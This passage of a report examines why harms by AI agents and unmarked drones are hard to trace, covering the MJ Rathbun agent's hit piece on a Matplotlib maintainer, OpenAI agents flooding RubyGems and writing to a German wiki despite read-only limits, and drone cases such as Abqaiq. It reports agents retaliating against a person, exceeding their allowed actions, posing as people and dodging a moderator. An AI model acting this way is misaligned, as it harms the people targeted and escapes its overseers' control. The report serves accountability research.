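# Holding autonomous systems accountable when their actions cannot be attributed

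## Why harm by an autonomous system can be hard to trace to anyone

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. Some drones work this way, as do AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a task through actions such as browsing, sending messages or running code. The person or organisation that deploys the system is its operator. When an autonomous system causes harm, the victim can often see in detail what it did and still not know who the operator was. That may leave nobody to sue, punish or ask to switch the system off.

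In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun, which identified itself as an AI agent, proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project accepts new code only with a human involved who understands it. The agent then looked into his past contributions and published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode a day later on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no central company could shut it down.

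Even the claim that an agent had published the hit piece needed checking. Part three of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the account's activity on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers work. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the hit piece appeared about eight hours in. No single person keeps up that schedule, though a person could have stepped in occasionally.

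Six days after the article, the operator came forward anonymously. Part four of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied having ordered the article or read it before it was published. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it was doing. They posted their statement on the agent's own blog, which is decent evidence that they controlled the agent but doesn't show who they are. Shambaugh found a few clues to their location and demographic but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. The operator was still anonymous on 9 March, when Weiss (2026) interviewed Shambaugh for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The only way Shambaugh could see to identify the operator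 was to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena Google, and hope that this led to a person.

### What stands behind an agent

A chatbot asked about a holiday drafts an itinerary, while an agent given the same request can go to the booking sites, compare prices and pay with a stored card, in an example from Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026). The agent program can run on a laptop, but the AI model behind it usually runs elsewhere, because hosting a strong model is costly and many of the best ones are available only as paid services. The company that hosts the model is called the model provider. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that a provider keeps the input, output, time, session and account of every call to the model for a limited time. Those records are valuable to an investigator, but they cover only the calls, and the provider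 does not see what the agent then does in the world.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. People can use and modify such a model without the developer's oversight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). If an operator runs one on their own hardware, no provider has a record of it. But hosting companies also rent out open-weight models, and the operator of a rented model has an account with the host.

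### From the event to someone who must answer for it

An investigator has to connect five things: the harmful event, the particular machine or running agent that caused it, the maker of the machine or the provider of the model, the operator, and the person or state that must answer for the harm.

Suppose an unmarked drone hits an electricity substation at night and breaks up. If several drones were in the air, witnesses may not be able to say which one struck, and a fire may destroy the wreckage. Any surviving parts may be widely sold, or the airframe may be homemade, so that no manufacturer has a record of it. A manufacturer that does recognise its product can name the first buyer, but that buyer may have resold it or had it stolen. If the police find the people who launched the drone, those people may be soldiers, hired criminals or enthusiasts acting alone, and the government they seem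 to have served may deny knowing them.

When an online agent causes harm, it can be hard to identify even the AI responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the first legal question will be "Which AI Did It?", and that it will be hard to answer because AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. The article imagines a house that has become a hub for computer crime, where 18 identical copies of one company's model work alongside another company's modules and some small helper models. The example raises the question of whether the copies are one agent or 18. The article uses "thin" for an identity that ties an agent to a human and "thick" for one that picks out the agent itself. An account name such as MJ Rathbun provides neither kind of identity.

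The next link, to the provider, is missing in the Rathbun case. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry names neither the operator nor the underlying model, and the operator said there were several models. Even if a provider had found the right session, it would have had only an account, which would not readily identify a person if the account holder had given false details. The last link is to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The principal and operator are often the same, but an employee may run an agent for a firm. One agent can also serve several principals at once, a complication that Tang and Saadé (2026) stress in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*.

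Investigators don't have to trace the links in order. For example, Rathbun's operator turned up, in a sense, while the provider was still unknown. But a link based on someone's own statement is no more reliable than the statement.

### Four ways the origin gets lost

Some systems are designed to hide their origin. Trend Micro describes a propaganda operation that one man ran with a set of scripts and named "Quantum Patriot." The scripts had Google's Gemini model write posts in the voice of a patriotic American veteran. One person can now do what once took a team, though Trend Micro's researchers were still able to reconstruct how the scripts worked.

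In other cases, the agent adopts a disguise that nobody planned. This has also been observed. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two incidents in which agents posed as real or invented people, one involving OpenAI's agents and the other in a British government security test. In both incidents, however, we know which organisation was running the agents. An agent that hides so well that nobody ever finds its operator is either a future concern or a case that, by its nature, nobody can report.

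Missing records are probably the most common cause, because they require no ill will from anyone. According to Tang and Saadé, an investigator would want to know who authorised the agent, where it ran, how its configuration changed over time, which policies governed it and where in a chain of agents the error arose. Few deployments keep records of all this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants spoke of a "traceability crisis". Shambaugh had no log of the agent's activity beyond what GitHub shows publicly. Sometimes the records exist but nobody can connect them. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had the traffic, and OpenAI had its own signs of something odd. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only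 when the two investigations came together. One proposal for making such connections possible in advance is to attach an ID to each running agent that leads to information about it.

Finally, an agent might have no principal at all, though this is a forecast. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine agents that earn money on a blockchain, pay for their own computing and carry on after their owner dies or loses the keys. They present the idea as speculative design and include a fictional technical standard dated 2035. Their nearest existing example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents. However, people set Spore.fun up, and it does not show an agent that has outlived everyone behind it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects AI systems to lose their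 owners by accident, by design or by spawning further systems, but concedes that owners today typically identify themselves because they want the profits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would deny such agents registration and let their credentials expire, and leaves open whether the law should ever recognise one as a person.

### Tracing, legal attribution and the responsibility gap

Suppose Shambaugh's subpoenas produced a name. That would complete the tracing, which establishes which machine, account or operator an action came from. Security researchers usually call this "attribution", but lawyers use the word to mean treating conduct as the act of a particular person or state under a rule of law. Facts alone do not settle legal attribution. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that an agent's conduct might count in law as that of its developer,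 its deployer, the firm that integrated it into a product or its user. Srinivasan (2026) adds that people debating liability still assume one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it, whereas deployments now combine agents from several companies.

Another failure is the responsibility gap, in which investigators know the system and its operator, yet no person seems to be at fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that nobody can sue the AI because it is not a legal person, and the owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the particular decision. Rathbun's operator has made roughly this argument, but it may be weaker than it sounds. By the operator's own account, they usually answered the agent's reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me", and the agent's personality file included an instruction not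 to stand down. A court might well consider this careless but might still find no legal wrong, since Shambaugh told Weiss that he did not consider the article libellous.

The three problems need different remedies. Better records make harm easier to trace, but they don't help a victim when the defendant is known and not legally at fault. Strict liability closes this responsibility gap by making an operator pay regardless of fault, but a victim can use it only if the operator can be identified.

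### What accountability is for

People want at least four things from accountability: to stop the harm, to compensate the victim, to deter others and to punish whoever deserves it. Each depends on a different part of the chain connecting the harm to whoever is responsible.

Finding the running agent and someone who can turn it off is enough to stop the harm. A provider can suspend an account without learning who owns it. Shambaugh asked the anonymous operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive while the operator remained anonymous.

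Compensation requires a party, not necessarily the operator, that has money and a legal obligation to pay. A tort scholar interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) notes that the legal system was built to redress harms by a person or corporation that answers to a court. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers giving some agents a legal identity because injunctions, audits and damages may need a stable target that can hold assets.

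Punishment requires the most evidence, because it needs a particular person and some proof of what that person did, knew or intended. In Shambaugh's own estimate of how the article came about, there was a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Which of these happened hardly matters for stopping the agent, but a criminal case would depend almost entirely on it, and odds like these would not be enough to convict anyone.

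Deterrence depends on how often operators expect to be found. A single high-profile identification may therefore have little effect, but a modest, reliable tracing system could deter many operators even if it sometimes fails.

### Are agents more anonymous than people?

This problem may not be new. Human attackers also hide behind false names and borrowed computers, and the police have been dealing with them for decades. Chocron and colleagues largely agree, even though they are proposing a tracing method and so have good reason to emphasize the problem. They write that agents use the same accounts and networks as people and leave much the same traces, and that existing methods of investigation are sufficient for a single incident.

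They reply that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations, with separate permissions and delays. They cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. They also point to the public catalogue of software flaws, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and the backlog grew even as staff processed 45% more entries than in any earlier year. Shambaugh makes the same point from the victim's side. He argues that the courts developed when one wrongdoer had a handful of targets, and that a remedy that takes two years is too slow for what he expects.

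The reply seems broadly right, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cataloguing flaws is a different job from finding culprits, and neither figure measures how many harms by agents go untraced. A large number of agents also doesn't always require many investigations. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports an independent estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. All of them led back to one company. Thousands of small operators with one careless agent each would be harder to handle, because each would require a separate investigation, as in the Rathbun case, and most of the cases would be too minor to justify a subpoena. Investigators can also use agents. Tang and Saadé report early deployments in which agents sort alerts and compare them with the profiles of known attackers, which shortens the time between detecting an attack and naming a source.

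## Finding who launched an unmarked drone

Unlike an AI agent, a drone is a physical object that sensors can track and someone may be able to recover. But different parties may have built it, sold it, launched it and ordered the launch. Most kinds of evidence identify only one of these parties, and it is easy to mistake proof of who made a drone for proof of who sent it. Markings don't settle the matter either, because a military can omit them and anyone can add false ones.

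### Drones that broadcast an identity

The quickest way to trace a drone is to read the identity it transmits. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally requires drones to have Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". According to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), manufacturers have had to build Remote ID into new drones since September 2022, and operators have had to comply since September 2023, with some leniency for the first six months. Owners of older drones can attach a separate module.

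The drone sends out a unique identifier, the time, and its position, altitude and speed. Drones with built-in equipment also send the control station's current position, while those with an add-on module send their takeoff location instead, which is less useful if the pilot has moved. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so most phones within range can pick it up. Only the FAA can match the identifier to an owner in its registration database, and it shares the result with police and security agencies but not with the public.

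A match shows who registered the drone, but not who was flying it. The broadcast position is often better evidence of that. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by three universities for the FAA, mapped flights detected by Remote ID receivers placed near airports and other aviation sites. In Terre Haute, Indiana, the researchers traced drone activity near a jail to a fast-food restaurant. That location wouldn't be enough to identify the pilot, but police could look there for witnesses and camera footage.

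The Remote ID rule covers only drones that must be registered, so it exempts those that weigh 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) or less and fly only for recreation. Clubs and schools can also apply for designated areas where people may fly without Remote ID as long as they stay in the area.

Compliance is incomplete even among people who register their drones. ASSURE obtained FAA figures for April 2025, which list Remote ID on 207,665 of 415,095 registrations (50%) for commercial and other non-recreational flying. For recreational flying, it was 139,166 of 456,169 (31%), which brings the combined share to about 40%. Some of the remaining drones may be unused or fly only in the designated areas, so these figures don't show that 60% of owners break the rule. They also exclude unregistered drones. The study's receivers can't provide a full count of those, because they detect only drones that broadcast.

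Even when a receiver picks up a drone's Remote ID signal clearly, police may not identify the operator in time. Receivers work at a range of about ten miles or less, the United States has no consolidated network of them, and most flights in the ASSURE study lasted less than 35 minutes. At the time of GAO's audit, a police officer who had captured an identifier had to send it to one of 25 FAA agents, who typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this process said it would significantly delay their response. The local agencies among them also knew little about Remote ID.

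Access has since improved. According to GAO's follow-up, the FAA had built an interface by January 2026 that lets authorised users retrieve registration data, and in March it showed state and local police an app that displays the data for drones flying nearby. The Department of Homeland Security expected to have a plan by the end of August 2025 for deploying its own app, but GAO was still waiting for an update in early 2026. The Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access.

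Faster lookups make it easier to find a tourist whose drone strays too close to an airport, but they do little to find an attacker, who can build a drone without the transmitter or use one that predates the rule. The European Union's requirement that many drones broadcast an identity has the same weakness. Justice officials told GAO that Remote ID could still help by elimination, since the FBI could set aside the registered drones and concentrate on the rest. That would work better if most drones complied, because a drone that broadcasts nothing now may well belong to a hobbyist who never bought the module.

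### Radio signals and radar tracks

If someone is steering the drone by radio, investigators can also use the control signals to find them. A receiver can estimate the direction a signal comes from, and bearings from two or more receivers in different places can be combined to locate the transmitter. This is evidence about the launcher, whereas most other physical evidence is about the maker. The police still have to connect a person to the location, for example through a witness, a vehicle or phone records.

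A drone that follows a stored route or guides itself may send no radio signals. In that case there is no controller to locate, and whoever launched it may have left the launch site before the attack.

Radar works without any cooperation from the drone, and a track that starts at take-off shows the launch site. But small drones fly low, where conventional air surveillance generally detects them poorly, and a track that starts in mid-air gives only a rough direction. Denmark's military surveillance, for instance, exists mainly to turn away other states' aircraft and ships. The Danish Defence Command's public summary of its own performance, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), concludes from Ukraine's experience that detecting drones takes a network of different sensors, including radar, cameras and microphones, with all their data in one system.

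Having several kinds of evidence matters most when the drone is disguised. A drone shaped like a bird mainly fools people, who may not report it or even remember it, but it may also be hard to tell from a real bird on radar. The shape doesn't hide a radio signal or the sound of a motor. But if the drone also flies without a radio link, investigators lose both the witnesses and the signal, and may have nothing to work with until they find wreckage.

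People also mistake other things for drones. In Folketinget's *Talepapir* (2025), the speaking notes for a Danish parliamentary hearing, a minister warns that an "air observation" is not necessarily a drone, because people report small planes and the light from wind turbine blades.

### The airport sightings of 2025

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for about four hours after people saw objects in its airspace. The police said the next day that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones and seemed to be showing off, according to the Associated Press's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Officials had sensibly decided not to shoot anything down over an airport full of passengers and planes, but this left investigators with no wreckage.

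More sightings followed across the region. *Drones over Denmark* (Szymański, 2025) lists airport closures at Copenhagen, Billund, Aalborg and Oslo, sightings in northern Germany, and reports from Sweden and Finland, all within a week. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Danish incidents the most serious hybrid attacks yet on the country's critical infrastructure, but didn't say who was behind them. Russia denied involvement.

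Nine months later the Copenhagen police closed the case without a suspect. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that they could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones at the airport. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) describes a survey of Denmark's 12 police districts. Eight had reached a conclusion, and none of them could establish that illegal drones had been flying. One of the eight, in south-east Jutland, had gone through radar and telephone data, surveillance video and witness statements. The confident first-day description of the pilot's skill and even mood therefore concerned aircraft that the police could not later show had existed.

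The week before, however, the armed forces had concluded from soldiers' reports and technical information that several of the nearly 200 observations by military units between 22 September and 6 October were drones. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the military was judging only sightings by its own units, largely at its own sites. It left other authorities' investigations out of its evaluation and wasn't preparing a criminal case. The chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, said that the evaluation had not looked at where the drones came from, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret konkluderer at der var droner i Danmark* (2026).

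Even a good sighting can establish little, as the military's examples show. At the Borris training area on 28 September, soldiers watched an object for about five minutes under a clear, starry sky. Several witnesses estimated its altitude at 150 to 200 metres, and some said it filled most or all of a rifle sight. Experienced marksmen then fired 43 shots at it. About 15 minutes before the shooting, someone had checked an earlier sighting on a flight-tracking service, which showed a commercial plane at 2,800 metres. Forsvarskommandoen later found no relevant air traffic over Borris at the time of the shots and thinks it unlikely that the soldiers fired at a crewed aircraft. The summary does not identify the object.

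Without a measured distance, a witness can't reliably tell a small object nearby from a large one far away. Forsvarskommandoen therefore wants equipment that can measure distance and record radar tracks, images and sound, by day and in the dark. At an air base on 26 September, observers used thermal equipment to confirm that they were seeing drones, and tried to jam them as they passed, with no visible effect. The drones may have been flying themselves, but the jammer may also have been too weak or on the wrong frequency, so the failed jamming is weak evidence of how they were controlled.

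Counting reports doesn't reliably show how many drones there were. Denmark didn't have a clear idea of how many drones normally fly over its bases, and the number of reports rose just as the military sent out more people to watch the sky. For the first week, units filed every sighting under the heading "drone incident", whether or not anyone had checked it. On 29 September the heading changed to "report of air observation", and a method for judging how likely each sighting was to be a drone followed the next day. The early reports are therefore particularly uncertain evidence of drone numbers.

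A careful operator or a run of mistaken sightings could have left this evidence, so it neither rules out Russian involvement nor shows that the Danes imagined everything. Justice Minister Nicolai Wammen was right that the adversary in hybrid warfare does not reveal itself, but that isn't evidence that there was an adversary. The uncertainty also matters legally, because only a state can violate another state's sovereignty. Forsvarskommandoen notes that one must know whose drone it is before calling its flight a violation.

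### What wreckage can prove

Wreckage shows that there was a drone, and a disguise matters much less once investigators can examine the machine. They can use an intact serial number to trace the drone through its manufacturer to the first buyer, who may not be the attacker. Without a serial number, the drone's shape, workmanship and components may still match a known design.

Homemade drones are harder to trace because each part has its own maker. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2020), which monitors UN sanctions, describes how the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, obtain engines, servomotors and electronics sold on the open market. A network of intermediaries exports the parts from industrialised countries to Houthi areas, where people build them into drones. An engine's manufacturer may be able to tell investigators who exported it and perhaps who the first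 intermediary was. With enough wrecks, investigators may uncover a whole purchasing network. But the manufacturer usually won't have known what the engine was for, and investigators can't tell who launched the drone from the country printed on a part.

Stored flight data can help investigators identify who launched a drone. Many drones record where they took off, the route they flew and the time, and the pilot's phone or controller may hold a copy. These records can be more useful than a serial number that leads only to a sale, because they describe the flight in question. But the memory may have burned, the data may be encrypted, or the drone may never have recorded anything. The recorded time or position can also be wrong, so investigators should compare the log with radar tracks, video or other independent evidence.

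Flying a drone without a radio link removes the evidence a receiver could have picked up, but evidence may remain in the drone's memory. To find its own way, the drone must carry instructions, such as a route, a map or a description of its target. If it comes down intact, it may reveal more about the plan than a piloted drone whose operator kept the map on the ground.

None of these finds is likely to identify a commander. Investigators usually need evidence from outside the drone to do that, such as intercepted orders, a witness or a payment. The 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry shows how much they can learn when there is plenty of wreckage but little other public evidence.

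### Abqaiq and Khurais

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Aramco oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and halved Saudi oil production. The National reports that the Houthis claimed responsibility. They were at war with a Saudi-led coalition and would have welcomed the credit, so the claim was weak evidence on its own.

UN experts examined the debris, along with remains from strikes earlier that year on Abha airport and on an oil facility at Afif. In June 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres reported that the drones and cruise missiles used against the oil facilities and the airport had come from Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2020). This is good evidence of where the weapons originated. But the Houthis had also claimed the Abha strikes. If they carried out those strikes with Iranian weapons, the use of Iranian weapons at Abqaiq can't by itself show that Iran launched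 that attack.

The Yemen panel concentrated on the launch point. If investigators can estimate a drone's range, they can rule out launch sites farther than that from the target. The panel judged that Houthi territory was too far away. It also found that the weapons had approached Abqaiq from the north or north-west and Khurais from the north or north-east, whereas weapons launched from Yemen would be expected to arrive from the south (RNZ, 2020). Direction is weaker evidence than range, because a drone can fly around a target before it turns in, but together they make it hard to argue that the weapons were launched from Yemen.

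Finding who launched an unmarked drone can depend on estimating its range, and some of the public reasoning about the drones that attacked Abqaiq, in Saudi Arabia, was loose. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, compares the attacking drone to the Chinese ASN-301, itself based on an Israeli design, and uses the ASN-301's range of 280 kilometres as a guide to the Iranian model's. It adds that a truck can launch up to 18 of the Chinese drones, the same number that the attackers reportedly used. Resemblance to a Chinese drone based on an Israeli design is weak evidence for naming a country. The range estimate is also doubtful, because the nearest part of Iraq is more than 400 kilometres from Abqaiq and most of Iran is more than 280 kilometres away. Taken literally, it would rule out Iraq and most of Iran as well as Yemen.

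People then repeated the panel's conclusion with more certainty than it had. The published text, quoted in The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*, describes the Houthis as "unlikely to be responsible" because the estimated range "does not allow for a launch from Houthi-controlled territory". The confidential version that reporters saw in January 2020 was firmer, and Middle East Eye quotes it as saying that Houthi forces "did not launch the attacks". A US government statement that February, carried in Iran Watch's *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020), went further, announcing that the panel had confirmed that the Houthis could not have launched the attack. It presented this as support for the view, held by the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that Iran was responsible.

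The published wording is more cautious about who launched the attack than about where it was launched. That caution is justified, because a range estimate can rule out a territory but not a group whose members might launch from somewhere else. Ukraine later launched drones this way in Operation Spider's Web, as Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) recounts. On 1 June 2025, it attacked Russian airbases across several time zones with roughly 100 small drones that it had smuggled close to their targets in wooden containers. An investigator who looked only at the drones' range would have correctly concluded that the attack started inside Russia, but would not have learned who was responsible. There is no public evidence that the Houthis did anything similar in 2019, but a range estimate alone can't exclude it.

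Ruling out Yemen also left open where the weapons came from. Middle East Eye had reported in 2019 that Iranian drones took off from Iraq, and it said the UN findings seemed to support that account. The findings are consistent with a launch from Iraq, but southern Iraq and south-western Iran both lie roughly north of the two sites, so the approach directions don't show which one the weapons came from. Iran denied any part in the attack, and the panel's report did not blame Iran. There is strong public evidence of who supplied the weapons and fairly strong evidence that they didn't fly from Yemen. This evidence supports Iranian responsibility more than Houthi responsibility, but it doesn't identify the unit that launched the attack or the person who ordered it.

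### Whether the drone chose its own target

Even when investigators know who launched a drone, they may still need to know whether a person picked the target. A pilot who deliberately steers a drone into a building has made a different decision from a commander who releases one to search an area for targets.

The best-known case comes from Libya, where forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel's account, reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mentions the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, and describes such weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Many people took this as the first report of a machine finding and attacking people on its own.

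The text describes convoys and soldiers as "remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, which would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had made every attack. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the text also doesn't say for certain that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. A statement about how a weapon was programmed doesn't establish how it behaved in a particular attack. STM, the drone's maker, denied that it could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

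*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that an autonomous drone looks the same as any other, so witnesses on the ground would have struggled to tell whether it had a link to an operator. The institute is also sceptical of manufacturers' claims about artificial intelligence. A company may have reason to exaggerate what its product can do when selling it and to play it down after a scandal, so neither statement is very reliable without technical evidence.

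Wreckage rarely shows whether a drone was flying autonomously in its last few minutes. A camera and a powerful processor show that it might have been able to recognise targets, and surviving software might show that it had an autonomous mode. But if the drone could also fly under human control, investigators would need an onboard log of commands, the operator's own records or a recording of the radio traffic at the time to find out which mode it was in. Even a recording that contains no commands is ambiguous, because the pilot may have lost the connection after choosing the target.

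This problem is becoming more common in Ukraine. The Lieber Institute's July 2026 commentary describes Russian and Ukrainian drones taking over more of the targeting and final approach because electronic warfare keeps cutting their connection to the pilot. This overview relies on other analysts' work and gives no count of how many drones now select targets themselves. It also warns against assuming that every impressive operation was autonomous, since Spider's Web reportedly had one human pilot for each drone.

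When drones act together, investigators may learn very little from a single wreck about who decided what. Early in the war, small Ukrainian teams left explicit records of people confirming each attack. In larger operations, software increasingly coordinates many drones, and planners expect to lose some, so no single drone shows how the group reached its targets. Analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes as having one lead drone that the others follow. If so, an investigator who recovers a follower might find only an instruction to follow, and would need the leader's records or those of whoever set the leader's parameters.

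The commentary therefore recommends logs that nobody can alter. They would record whether the sensors agreed, how confident the system was in identifying a target, what drove that judgement and when each step happened. These logs would help a great deal in reconstructing an attack if investigators could get them. But the operator's own government may refuse to share them, and an enemy who captures the drone has reasons to release only some of the records. A log also cannot show whether the sensor data was accurate. If an adversary spent weeks feeding false information to a group of drones, their logs could all record the same military target even though it was never there.

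## Tracing anonymous AI agents from the evidence they leave in public

An AI agent's posts and uploads often stay online with a date, an account name and sometimes a network address. Anyone can study them without a subpoena or an AI company's help. In September 2026, independent researchers used such evidence to trace several strange incidents from that spring to agents that OpenAI was running.

An investigator has to establish whether the actor was an AI agent rather than a person or an ordinary script, whether traces on different websites come from one group of agents, whose agents they were, and whether the owner has confirmed it. Each of these questions needs its own evidence, since a text may be obviously machine-written and still contain no sign of whose machine wrote it.

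### Telling an agent from a person

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed to have 1.5 million agents. These belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each, and people could also post as agents. An account with an agent's name might therefore be one of hundreds belonging to the same person, and that person might have written the post.

Agents probably wrote much of what appeared on Moltbook. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that the comments came too fast and in too large a number for people to have written them all. The blogger's own agent also produced similar comments when asked. But the post adds that any particularly interesting contribution might have started with a human. Since people share the interesting posts, the famous examples are worse evidence of what agents do than the dull majority. The Rathbun case had the same difficulty,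 since the account's round-the-clock activity didn't show who had decided to attack Shambaugh.

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) ran some of the suspicious software packages from the attack through the detector Pangram, which classed them as 100% AI-generated. They treat this as evidence that agents were responsible, but not that the agents were OpenAI's.

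Even the first of those inferences needs other evidence. A detector tests how a text was produced, not who decided to publish it, and a human attacker can ask a chatbot for code and upload it. Programmers now use AI for so much of their work that machine-written code is weak evidence of whether a person was in charge.

Detectors also make mistakes, which matter most when an investigator uses a detector to search for suspects. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work would flag 1,000 out of 100,000 human-written packages. Kitts and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they tested packages that already looked suspicious for other reasons.

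Behaviour is usually better evidence than style. An investigator can look at how fast an account works, whether it ever stops long enough for a person to sleep, and what it does when something fails. After a failure, a simple script tends to repeat the same step or stop, while an agent may try a different approach. A determined person may also try different approaches, but not thousands of times in a few days.

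### The RubyGems flood

RubyGems is the main public library of packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May 2026, it received more than 2,000 packages from newly created accounts. RubyGems suspended new registrations for about four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Maciej Mensfeld of its security team called the episode a "major malicious attack". According to SecurityWeek, Mensfeld thought the target was RubyGems itself and worried that the uploads were hiding something more sophisticated.

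The security company Socket examined a cluster of more than 150 packages, which it named GemStuffer. The packages collected council calendars, agendas and committee links from the websites of three London boroughs, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark, and stored them in RubyGems. All of this material was already public on the councils' sites. Socket thought the packages might be spam, a trial run for a worm, an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how someone could abuse a package library. The scraper theory was close to the truth, but none of the four explained why anyone would go to this trouble to collect public council records.

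Investigators often identify an attacker by asking who would benefit. That reasoning failed here because it assumes the attacker wanted what the attack obtained. Criminals and spies had little use for Southwark's agendas, but an agent answering a research question might well look for them, regardless of what it disrupted in the process.

Hundreds of the packages had a clue to their owner in their names, which contained "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. The first appeared on 8 May, three days before the flood. On 7 July, OSV's *MAL-2026-8205* (2026), an entry in a public database of software security problems, listed one of them, oaifx9667097, as malicious. Such an entry warns programmers not to install a package, and its writer doesn't need to know who made the package. The three letters are also easy to overlook in front of a string of random characters, or to mistake for somebody's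 initials.

### A message board on an old German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for misbehaving AI agents. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they did this partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were answering timed research questions and used the wiki to share answers. Their task allowed them to read the web but not to write on it, and they found ways around that limit.

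The evidence that these were agents is very strong. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the edits came at superhuman speed and concentrated on the kind of technical question AI companies use to train and test models. The users called themselves and each other agents. Their posts also followed a timetable. In one example, the agents believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a wait of about 43 minutes, then much less time for the later questions. A prankster could fake a few such messages, but would have had little reason to fake thousands on a site almost nobody read.

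Showing that the agents belonged to OpenAI was harder, and no single clue was enough. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". But anyone can pick such a name, and language models sometimes get their own maker wrong.

Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies. Some of the agents also connected through Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean, and Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. The cloud addresses are consistent with OpenAI but barely distinguish it from other large AI developers.

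The best clue came from human visitors to the wiki. DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' network addresses, and addresses related to OpenAI first appeared in the log on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. The log shows 33 OpenAI-related addresses on 26 June, and that day accounts for 30% of the visits the researchers attribute to people at the company.

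OpenAI most likely found its own agents on the wiki and switched them off. The stop could have been a coincidence, if the agents' task happened to end that day. The moderator's deletions could also have driven them away, though earlier deletions hadn't. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Neither possibility explains why people at OpenAI were reading an almost abandoned German wiki. Somebody could have alerted them to another company's agents, but then the agents would probably not have stopped a day later.

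#### What OpenAI confirmed

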